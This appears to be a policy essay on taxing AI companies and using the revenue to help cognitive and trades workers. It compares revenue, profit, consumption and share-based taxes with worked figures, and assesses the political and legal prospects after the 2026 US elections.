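The simplest way to tax the owners of AI is to tax their profits, but Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable as of October 2026 and so paid no federal corporate income tax. Their suppliers and largest backers are profitable, but paid effective rates well below the official 21% in 2025: Amazon paid 1.4%, Microsoft 2.4%, Meta 3.6% and Alphabet 7.9%. Much of that gap probably comes from deducting the cost of new data centres immediately. Those deductions delay tax, so the companies may pay more when construction slows.

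A tax on windfall profits would not discourage investment if it reached only true rents. In practice, rents are hard to separate from luck. Suppose investors put $100 into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth returns $1,100. The winner seems to have made a windfall of $1,000, but the investors as a group earned 10%. If the government took half of the winner's gain and ignored the nine failures, the group would get back only $600 of its $1,000. Korinek and Lockwood note that a tax on rents has to treat losses and gains alike, which means paying companies back when they lose money, an awkward policy for a government that wants revenue from AI companies now.

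Much of the gain also never appears as profit. If an AI company's shares rise, its owners owe no income tax until they sell. If they hold the shares until they die, their heirs owe income tax only on gains after the death, a rule called step-up in basis. *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI*, from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), includes stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations among its options. ITEP proposes taxing some gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs.

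Gordon and Patel would tax capital income in general, not AI specifically. They cite a model by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI reduces the federal debt most when it puts workers out of jobs and its gains go to people with the highest incomes. Even in that case, taxes apply to only a fraction of the gains, and taxing all of them at ordinary rates would bring the debt below its current share of the economy.

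The evidence on profits supports a broad tax. Profits have also soared in the drug and fossil fuel industries, and most of the fall in labour's share of income came before generative AI, so a tax on AI alone would miss most of the shift in income from workers to owners. A broad tax would also avoid the need to define tokens, robots and AI companies.

There are also good arguments against relying on higher taxes on capital. Bearer-Friend told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinationals, so "we still need something new". A revenue tax collects money from companies that are growing fast without making profits, and a data-centre tax can pay for local costs that a tax on capital gains doesn't address. Higher taxes on capital would also fall on people who have nothing to do with AI, such as a plumber who sells a business on retirement. A large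 exemption could fairly easily protect those people. Taxing multinationals is harder, because a broad tax on capital can't reach the profits they report in low-tax countries unless Congress also changes the rules on those profits.

Another objection, from Korinek and Lockwood, is that taxing the ordinary return on capital discourages saving and investment. Physical workers would also lose if firms bought fewer of the machines those workers need. Combining an immediate deduction for equipment with a higher corporate rate would largely avoid this harm, because the tax would fall only on returns above the ordinary one, like the extra $40 in the server example above. Ending the deduction for data centres, as Wyden and Warner propose, would tax the ordinary return as well.

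### Consumption, and what to tax at each stage

Korinek and Lockwood would move gradually from taxing wages to taxing what people buy. About 170 countries have a value-added tax (VAT), but the US has no national one. Muresianu also wants a VAT, to replace part of the income tax, so the idea has support both from people who expect AI to transform the economy and from people who doubt it. A VAT avoids taxing a product several times because each business gets back the tax it paid on its purchases. It also taxes AI companies' owners when they spend their gains, wherever in the economy those gains first appeared.

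A permanent consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If everything costs 25% more, $100 of wages or existing savings buys what $80 bought before, but new saving still earns its full return. Shareholders can't avoid the tax by moving their money from AI to property, because they pay it when they spend the money.

The usual objection to a VAT is that poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the tax takes proportionally more from them. The government could offset this with equal payments to everyone. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation prefers extending existing VATs to more digital services over "a new, regressive tax" on AI. Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on tokens and robot services as long as they apply only to final customers.

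Korinek and Lockwood argue that the right tax depends on how far automation has gone. In today's economy, taxes on wages remain the main source of revenue. In a first stage, where AI does much of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces, taxes on consumption become the main source. They consider taxing computing power and robots a mistake in that stage because it discourages useful investment.

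Such taxes become useful in a second stage, where AI systems run companies and reinvest nearly everything in more data centres and power plants. People would then earn little and buy only a small part of what the economy produced, so taxes on wages and consumption would raise little. The government would have to decide how much of these companies' capital to take for people each year and how much to leave to grow. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If the capital were worth $100 trillion and grew by 10% a year before tax, people would receive $4 trillion and the capital would still grow by 6%.

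For now, the main weakness of a consumption tax is that it leaves wealth untaxed until it is spent. Someone who owns $10 billion of AI shares and spends $50 million a year pays tax only on the $50 million. Korinek and Lockwood can reasonably treat the rest as wealth that will be taxed when the owner or an heir spends it. In the meantime, the owner can use it to control companies and finance political campaigns, so a consumption tax would do more for the living standards of electricians and office workers than for their share of economic power.

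## What could the money do for cognitive and trades workers?

A tax on AI revenue at its 2026 level would raise too little to change most workers' incomes much. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion of annualised revenue by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). A 3% tax on that would raise $3 billion a year, or about $11 for each of the roughly 270 million American adults. Paying every adult $1,000 would cost $270 billion. To raise that much, a 3% tax would need AI revenue of $9 trillion, which is 90 times the July figure and more than a quarter of US GDP.

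Even the $3 billion depends on how companies record revenue. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion under OpenAI's method and $70 billion under Anthropic's. At 3%, the tax would differ by $600 million a year.

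Annualised figures also overstate what a tax would collect. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, which gave about $81 billion at the end of October. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, multiplied the company's actual revenue in the September quarter by four and got about $68 billion.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that AI spending is too small a tax base to matter. Michel points out that even if AI spending reaches $1.4 trillion next year, an optimistic forecast, taxing all of it at 100% would not cover the federal deficit, let alone new income support. High rates would also shrink the spending or push it abroad. Covering the deficit is a high bar, since the bills in Congress don't aim to do that. But a 3% tax on $1.4 trillion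 would raise $42 billion, or about $155 per adult, so Michel is right that a modest AI tax can't pay for a large universal income.

But the base is growing fast. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. It would reach $9 trillion in about four years if it tripled every year, or in six and a half if it doubled every year. Forecasters have underestimated this growth before. However, customers would need to have $9 trillion to spend, and Anthropic warns investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

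### What return would Sanders's fund need?

Senator Bernie Sanders's fund would start with far more money because it would take shares instead of revenue. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, estimate that the government's half of the companies would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the shares' average value each year, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). That comes to $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for every American, which matches Sanders's estimate.

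The shares would therefore have to return 5% a year in cash. The fund could not sell the shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. A company worth 20 times its annual profit would have to pay out all of that profit to yield 5%. Ehsan puts Alphabet at 13 times its annual profit and Amazon at 38 times, so Alphabet would have to pay out about 65% of its profit and Amazon nearly twice its profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the September quarter. If the shares paid dividends of 1 to 2%, as large American companies typically do, each person would get $200 to $400.

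Most of the $7 trillion would also have to come from companies that sell chips and computing power. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe OpenAI and Anthropic as heading for trillion-dollar stock market listings. Half of both companies would be worth about $1 trillion, and paying out 5% of that would give each person about $145. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest the fund could regularly sell some shares, which would solve the cash problem, but the bill that Roll Call describes rules out sales.

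### What faster growth would add to the budget

AI would also bring in money through existing taxes. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that debt would instead reach 136% of GDP if AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and everyone's income grew in proportion.

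New tax revenue accounts for only 2 of those 39 points. Another 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so a retired electrician would fall further behind a working one. Congress could use this money for new programmes only if it let existing spending shrink relative to GDP, but in the past it has kept most spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable by that measure.

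The harshest of the four scenarios matters more for redistribution. Productivity grows a full percentage point faster, AI permanently puts 6% of workers out of work, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Debt is 49 points lower than projected. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only 15% of that capital income. If it collected 25.9%, the average federal tax rate of the richest fifth, debt would be 94 points lower. The economy is 35% larger than projected by then, so the higher rate would raise about 2.8% of GDP more a year. In an economy of today's size, that would be around $900 billion, or more than $3,000 an adult.

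AI's fiscal gains shrink when it disrupts the labour market and the government helps the people affected. The Budget Lab at Yale found that debt would level off as a share of the economy in its most optimistic scenario, with strong growth and no mass unemployment, but that large job losses and aid for people who can't find work reduced the improvement (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) describes a working paper in which AI could cut deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of that.

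### How the tax itself changes pay

A tax on AI changes the pay of both groups before the government spends any of the money. In the earlier worked example, physical workers and cognitive workers each produce one unit, and AI adds a second unit of cognitive output. Suppose a heavy tax halves what AI produces, so that total cognitive output falls from 2 to 1.5. Cognitive workers' pay then rises from 0.22 to 0.32, while physical workers' pay falls from 0.89 to 0.72. The economy's total output falls from 1.33 to 1.20.

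If AI companies still need 0.22 a unit to stay in business, the tax is the other 0.10 of the price. It raises 0.05 on AI's remaining half unit. Physical workers have lost 0.17, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. They lose more than the government collects because the tax raises the price of all the cognitive work they buy, whether humans or AI do it.

The table compares this with a tax that takes half of the AI owners' income without reducing AI use. In both cases, the government splits the revenue equally between the two groups of workers.

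| | Physical workers | Cognitive workers | Owners of AI | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| Tax that halves AI use | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Tax on half of owners' income | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.33 |

The owners keep 0.11 under either tax. The tax on AI use does more for cognitive workers because it protects them from competition with AI, while the tax on owners' income leaves both cognitive and trades workers better off than no tax. A programmer and an electrician could therefore reasonably want different taxes. Real taxes fall somewhere between these two, and taxes on returns above what investors needed to justify investing come closest to leaving AI use unchanged.

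The comparison could change if untaxed AI drove many cognitive workers into physical jobs. If the physical workforce grew by half while AI kept cognitive output at 2, physical workers would earn 0.65, less than the 0.72 they would earn if a tax kept everyone in place. Taxing AI use to help trades workers therefore makes sense only if cognitive workers would otherwise move into the trades quickly, and apprenticeships make that unlikely in the next few years.

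The tax in the example adds 44% to the price of AI. If AI companies passed on all of a 3% tax, physical pay in the example would fall by about 1.5% and cognitive pay would rise by 3%.

A tax on data centres could hurt the trades more directly. If it led companies to cancel $10 billion of construction, electrical contractors would lose $4.5 billion to $7 billion of work, based on the electricians' union's estimate of the contractors' share of the cost.

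### Cash for everyone

The effect of the revenue depends heavily on how many people share it. The table shows what a 3% tax could pay for in a year, based on either the two companies' July revenue ($3 billion) or forecast total AI spending ($42 billion).

| Use of the money | With $3 billion | With $42 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment to every adult | $11 each | $155 each |
| Unemployment pay of 75% of wages instead of 50%, for 26 weeks | 265,000 laid-off graduates | 3.7 million laid-off graduates |
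| Equal percentage cut in everyone's payroll tax | $18 for a typical electrician | $250 for a typical electrician |
| Public care jobs at $45,000 each | 67,000 jobs | 930,000 jobs |

The second row assumes graduates on the median wage of $1,740 a week and no cap on benefits. The $45,000 in the last row covers a care aide's typical pay of about $35,000 plus an assumed $10,000 for other costs.

Equal payments raise low earners' incomes by the largest percentage. A payment of $1,000 is worth 2.9% of a year's pay to a care aide, 1.4% to a typical full-time electrician and 1.1% to a typical graduate. If both the electrician and the graduate received it, the electrician's income would rise from 79.1% of the graduate's to 79.4%, which would barely shift economic power. The payment would replace about three days' pay for a graduate who has lost a job.

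Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the revenue from any AI tax to go directly to people instead of the general budget, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Payments large enough to live on would cost far more than any such tax could raise. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each person, slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. If the payments replaced existing benefits, more of the money would go to childless, healthy, middle-income people of working age and less to the poor.

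Alaska is the longest American test of small universal payments. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil-funded Permanent Fund since 1982, in recent decades usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, although the share of people working part-time had risen by 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason is that residents spend the money locally, which creates jobs, including for plumbers and builders. The dividend is too small to show much about the effects of a $15,000 payment, which could persuade many more people to work less, though that would be less of a problem if there were too few jobs.

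### Help for people who lose their jobs

The same money provides much more per person if it goes only to people who have lost work. They may need support for years. A decade after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Employment eventually recovered in places hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s, but mostly because new people took the new jobs.

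Dynan and colleagues compare several forms of help. Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It already exists, and nobody has to prove that AI caused the layoff. It also helps electricians laid off when a data centre is finished. It does little for young graduates whom employers never hired, and it stops once someone takes a worse-paid job.

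Wage insurance covers part of that pay cut. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, paid those aged 50 or older half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Eligible workers were more likely to find work, and their long-run earnings were not notably different. The programme's authorisation has lapsed, so it no longer covers new layoffs.

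Wage insurance could draw office workers into the trades if it were extended to younger people and had no cap. An analyst who earned $90,000 and started an electrical apprenticeship at $42,000 would receive an extra $24,000 a year for two of the four or five years of training. An apprentice who came from a warehouse and did the same work would get nothing extra, which many people would find unfair. Established electricians would also face more competition once the subsidised newcomers qualified.

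Retraining has a mixed record. Training and other support from Trade Adjustment Assistance raised workers' earnings over the following decade, but the gain had faded by the end of it, perhaps because technology kept changing what employers wanted. Programmes that screen applicants, train them for occupations that local employers are hiring for and support them along the way have produced large and lasting gains. Apprenticeships have similar features, and the electrical trade has more applicants than places, so subsidising places would probably do more than paying people to apply.

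Office clerks may need this help most. Research that Dynan and colleagues cite finds that workers highly exposed to AI are on average better able to move to other jobs, but that millions would struggle, many of them in clerical and administrative work. Aid based on a percentage of former pay gives the most to analysts, who need it less.

Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund combines several of these ideas. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three new taxes, on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies, plus $30 billion from the Treasury that the fund would repay over time. Unemployment pay would rise to at least 75% of former wages for 26 weeks. Grants would fund paid routes into jobs that depend on physical presence, judgment and relationships. Small businesses would also get support.

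The initial $30 billion would give each adult only $110 in cash, but it could pay for a year of training for a million people at $30,000 each. Trades workers would gain from the higher unemployment pay and perhaps from help to start their own firms, but those in occupations the trainees entered would face more competition. If most of the trainees went into care and teaching, trades workers would gain on balance.

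### Payroll-tax cuts and public jobs

Cutting payroll taxes would lower the cost of employing people instead of raising the cost of AI. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the Wall Street Journal that fixing the difference between how workers and machines are taxed could work better than a tax on computing, PYMNTS reports. Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employment by roughly 15%, but it would also remove $1.8 trillion of revenue and weaken the idea that workers have earned their Social Security benefits. Cutting payroll taxes by a tenth would save a typical full-time electrician and their employer about $1,070 a year between them. Funding that cut would take a 3% tax on $6 trillion of AI revenue.

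Michel objects that payroll taxes don't discourage hiring, because workers bear them through lower pay. If so, a cut would eventually raise pay rather than create jobs. Workers would still gain, but a graduate would gain more dollars than an electrician, because the tax is a percentage of earnings up to a limit. Congress could avoid that by exempting only the first part of everyone's earnings. People without a job would get nothing directly.

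Public building would do the most for trades workers. In the 1930s, two federal programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration, each employed about 3 million people when the labour force was about 50 million. Dynan and colleagues doubt that public works could do this again, because modern construction needs skilled workers and equipment. Public works are therefore a good way to support electricians and plumbers, but a poor way to employ former office workers. Public projects would compete with data centres for crews if they started during the data-centre boom, but could replace the lost work if they started after it.

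Care jobs would suit displaced office workers better, because many need little training or equipment and more older people will want care than can afford it. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, AI puts about 10 million people out of work, and employing all of them at $45,000 each would cost about $460 billion a year. The programme would also help trades workers by employing people who might otherwise compete for physical jobs.

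In a refugee camp, employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. A refugee camp is very different from an American suburb, but the result suggests that a job can have value beyond its pay, which is a reason not to judge these programmes only by income.

### Owning a share of AI

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares, according to Roll Call. Cognitive and trades workers would gain in the same way, and those without savings would gain the most relative to their wealth.

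The public's gain depends on how the government gets the shares. If it borrows $1 trillion at 4% and the fund earns 7%, the profit is $30 billion a year, or about $110 an adult. If share prices fall by 20%, the public loses $200 billion and still owes the debt. Dynan and colleagues call borrowing to buy shares a leveraged bet. Taking shares as a tax avoids the debt. It is also harder for companies to escape than a tax on profits, because shifting profits to save tax leaves more for shareholders, and the public would be one of them.

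The government could instead put shares into individual accounts. If people could sell whenever they liked, an apprentice could sell some to buy a van, but others would make bad decisions and end up with nothing. Locking the accounts until retirement would prevent that, but it wouldn't help someone who loses a job at 40.

AI shares would also insure cognitive workers better than trades workers. A market researcher whose job disappears because AI works well would own shares that have probably risen in value. For an electrician who wires data centres, the end of the AI boom would reduce both the amount of work and the value of the shares. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would protect the electrician better. Alaska's fund similarly invests its oil money in a wide range of assets that it can sell when it needs cash.

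### Protecting in-person work

Kording and Marinescu suggest using taxes to protect demand for physical work directly. While automation is under way, a tax on virtual substitutes for physical goods and in-person services would keep more customers buying from people.

The tax would do more for tutors, receptionists and shop staff than for plumbers, since chatbots can't repair pipes. It would also hold back output and raise prices for people who rely on virtual services, such as patients who live far from a clinic. Officials would have to decide which products count as substitutes, which would be hard because an online lesson might replace a local teacher or reach a child who would otherwise have no teacher.

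Kording and Marinescu are wary of a general AI tax for a similar reason. It would be hard to separate AI that replaces workers from AI that makes them more valuable. They think their proposed subsidies for physical equipment would be easier to target, though some of the money would pay for equipment that firms would have bought anyway.

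## Is such redistribution politically unlikely?

Congress is unlikely to tax AI before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Trump can veto a tax, and the Democrats, who won both houses in November 2026, cannot override him without Republican votes. After he leaves office, the odds depend mostly on how well public support survives a well-funded campaign against a tax, and the 2026 elections gave mixed evidence on that. Candidates backed by AI and crypto money did badly in close races, yet heavily Democratic California rejected a tax on billionaires.

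### Can wealthy opponents block a tax?

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mainly to pay for health care. With about 60% of the votes counted, it had 44.4% support (Backus, *California Prop 40 results*, 2026). By 10 November, it was clear that voters had rejected it (Scripps News, *Billionaires spent big to fight California wealth tax. Voters rejected it*, 2026).

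Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes. California Voters Sent Mixed Signals With Ballot Measures* (2026) puts the funds of the campaign against California's billionaire tax at $378 million, mostly from Silicon Valley billionaires. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million. Donations this large make financial sense for people who would owe the tax. Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, so a $100 million donation is worth making if it lowers the tax's chance of passing by more than two percentage points.

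Support for the measure fell by 6 points in the last two months, which turned a narrow lead into a clear defeat. The money probably explains some of the fall, but the tax also divided the Democrats. The state party and the California Labor Federation supported it, while Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the largest teachers' union opposed it. Political scientist Thad Kousser blamed the design, under which nearly all the revenue would have gone to health care, while schools and other services stood to lose money if billionaires left the state and stopped paying income tax there.

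Billionaires also gave $159 million to promote Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets in California (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). It passed with 51.3% after leading with 54% in the early count. Later ballots were less favorable to the billionaires' side, so Proposition 40's final margin was probably also narrower than the early figures. Proposition 42 would stop California from copying Senator Bernie Sanders's levy on AI companies' shares, but it doesn't bind Congress. It also might not cover a tax on AI revenue, because revenue is not property.

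In the same election, however, Californians made a tax on high incomes permanent and rejected a measure that would have made it harder for local governments to raise taxes. Brandon Castillo, a ballot-measure strategist, said voters will pay when they believe the money will reach a good cause. An AI tax that paid for apprenticeships or care workers would therefore have a better chance than one whose revenue went into the general budget.

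Spending helped candidates much less. Crypto and AI companies put $250 million into super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that, by the morning after the election, the companies' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

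This is weaker evidence about AI money than it looks. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto companies supplied most of the $250 million and spent $58.6 million on three races they lost. They backed Republicans in all three, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of those candidates would have lost anyway.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Two of its groups spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million there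 supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

But AI companies have not yet had to fight a serious tax proposal. A 3% revenue tax would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 billion a year, nearly 40 times what all the AI super PACs spent over the election. Sanders's levy would take shares worth about $7 trillion. If the companies' owners spent 0.1% of that to stop it, they would spend $7 billion. Proposition 40 is therefore probably a better guide than the candidate races to how they would fight a large tax.

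### Would majorities in polls survive a campaign?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69% of people in one survey supported forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public wealth fund. That is remarkably high support for one of the most radical proposals, but most people had probably never heard an argument against it.

For *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP, a group that works on ways to share the gains from AI, and the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked about 79 economic policies. Respondents read a short argument for and against each policy, then had to choose a side. Majorities still supported 61 of the policies, 48 of them by at least 15 points (a split of at least 57.5% to 42.5%).

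Proposition 40 gives a rough idea of how far a real campaign could shift voters. If 6% of voters moved from support to opposition, a lead of 15 points would shrink to 3, and any lead under 12 points would disappear. Some of the policies that passed CSAIP's test would probably fail at the ballot box. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because CSAIP's respondents had already heard an opposing argument, but one sentence in a survey is weaker than months of advertising.

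In the CSAIP survey, policies on jobs and training kept much more of their support than taxes or public ownership did. People liked taxes more when they knew what the money was for, as in proposals to fund training, apprenticeships and care work through progressive taxes. This fits the California results and gives politicians a reason to put the spending first in any AI tax bill.

Working Families Power, an advocacy group allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, asked about both retraining and who should pay for it in its own poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* reports that at least 80% wanted government support for retraining people who lose jobs to AI, and that respondents wanted large corporations that replace workers to help pay for it. The poll oversampled swing districts and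 defined the working class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings, so its results don't describe voters in general. Asking about a tax together with retraining also makes the tax sound better than asking about it alone.

The wording matters even more in the July survey of competitive congressional districts by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project. *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents agreed that technology executives were "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products", while only 22% preferred a description of them as successful entrepreneurs. Neither description resembles what voters would read on a ballot. On a simpler and more useful question in the same survey, 65% had an unfavourable view of AI companies.

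Most of these polls, and some of the outlets that publicise them, come from groups that want more redistribution or help Democrats win elections. The progressive news site Common Dreams covered one poll that found AI campaign money toxic in key states (*Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026)) and another that found hostility to AI companies in swing districts (*Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants* (2026)). But *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman 2026) reports a university survey that also found distrust of big technology companies in both parties and majority support for more regulation of AI. The distrust is real, though wanting AI companies regulated is different from wanting them taxed.

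Other issues may move people more than job loss does. Of the messages Navigator Research tested, the one about AI and jobs was the weakest, and those about harm to children and rising costs were the strongest. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger about data centres, which voters associate with higher electricity bills, helped Democrats in November. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and even 53% of Republicans in Navigator's survey viewed them unfavourably.

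This anger could make a tax on data centres easier to pass than a tax on tokens, but it could also lead voters to keep data centres out of their county instead of taxing them. The county would then get no tax revenue or electricians' jobs from them.

### What can Congress do before 2029?

By 5 November, Democrats had won 253 of the 435 seats in the new House of Representatives, with 27 races still undecided, according to *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Winning all 27 would have given them 280 seats, short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto when every member votes. An override also takes two-thirds of the Senate, where Democrats fall much further short.

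The Senate filibuster is a smaller obstacle to a tax than to regulation. A minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed, but Congress can pass tax changes through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Democrats would still need the support of their own moderates, some of whom dislike higher taxes, and the president could veto the bill.

AI taxes are also missing from the party's main plans. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) lists bills to protect consumers from electricity costs linked to data centres, require independent tests of advanced AI and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Representative Greg Casar's August bill to tax tokens or AI revenue and the other AI tax bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have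 to introduce them again.

Democrats are more openly interested in taxing the rich. Representative Ro Khanna and Sanders want an annual 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Senator Chris Van Hollen would raise the top tax rate on capital gains from 23.8% to 35.8% and add a surtax on incomes over $1 million. An AI founder with $10 billion of shares who sold none of them could owe close to $500 million a year under the wealth tax and nothing on the shares under Van Hollen's plan. If the founder sold shares at a $1 billion gain, Van Hollen's higher rate would add $120 million in tax.

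Andrew Lautz and Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation expect such proposals to be mainly political messaging for the next two years, but also to shape later policy. That seems right, because parties often write bills before they have the power to pass them and pass them later, when in government.

A crisis could speed up redistribution. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said the probability of AI legislation "is much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Congress could also attach AI rules to a budget or defence bill that has to pass. A divided Congress redistributed money quickly in March 2020, when a Democratic House and a Republican Senate agreed on payments of up to $1,200 to most adults, and Trump signed the bill within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns. But Congress borrowed the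 money, so mass job losses might lead to cash for displaced workers well before a tax on AI.

The Trump administration might also acquire AI shares without a tax. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 policymakers were looking at government stakes in AI companies as one answer to job losses. In August 2025, the administration had taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, most of which the government had already promised. Such a stake gives the government a share of future gains but does not guarantee workers any of the money.

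### Courts, states and other countries

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, has raised doubts about Sanders's share levy. The levy faces a legal difficulty because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states in proportion to their population. The Supreme Court has long treated property taxes as direct. California has about 12% of the US population, so under this rule it would have to supply about 12% of the revenue from a levy on AI companies, even though it is home to many of the largest. Wyoming would owe its portion even if it had no AI companies.

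Sanders's bill describes its target as "systemically important AI activity", presumably so that courts will see the levy as a tax on doing business, which Congress doesn't have to divide among the states. Opponents could reply that taking half of a company's shares is a tax on owning it, or a seizure of property for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

A tax on unsold gains or on billionaires' wealth would face a similar fight. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies that had kept their profits. The majority avoided deciding whether Congress can tax gains that nobody has yet received, but four of the nine justices indicated that it can't without dividing the tax among the states by population.

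These doubts hardly affect the more modest proposals. Congress has taxed the sale of particular products since it taxed whiskey in 1791, and taxes on AI revenue or electricity would work in much the same way. Legal risk therefore rises with the amount of money at stake, so a 3% revenue tax would be the easiest to defend in court and the share levy among the hardest.

States have less freedom than Congress to tax AI. A federal law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, forbids them to tax online commerce more heavily than similar offline commerce. A company could use it to challenge a state tax on tokens, arguing that the state doesn't tax the same advice when it comes from a human consultant. Big companies can also choose where to build, so many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract them. Trump said after the election that he would work with states that "want to become RICH"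 by embracing AI.

Competition between states is less of an obstacle to taxing data centres if voters in most communities reject them, because a state that taxes them loses little and companies have fewer other places to build. This matters only for taxes tied to a location. A tax on sales to a state's residents gives companies no reason to build elsewhere, although courts could still strike it down.

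Countries face pressure from Washington as well as from each other. Canada planned a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, but dropped it in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States that year. Foreign governments can therefore tax American technology companies, but the risk is greater for larger or more dependent trading partners of the US.

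### Would the winners and losers vote as Karp expects?

If AI weakens Democratic-leaning professionals and strengthens working-class men, as Karp predicted, redistribution could pit professionals who want help against trades workers who don't want to pay for it.

For now, the people Karp expects to lose from AI are more optimistic about it than others. In a survey of American workers by the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling company Ipsos, 46% of those with a college degree expected AI to help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) also reports that 51% of workers think the benefits of AI at work will go only or mostly to owners and executives, while 6% think workers will get most of them. Two-thirds expect AI to make work worse overall, a share that varies little with education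 or income. The coalition for taxing AI could therefore include many people who stand to gain from AI.

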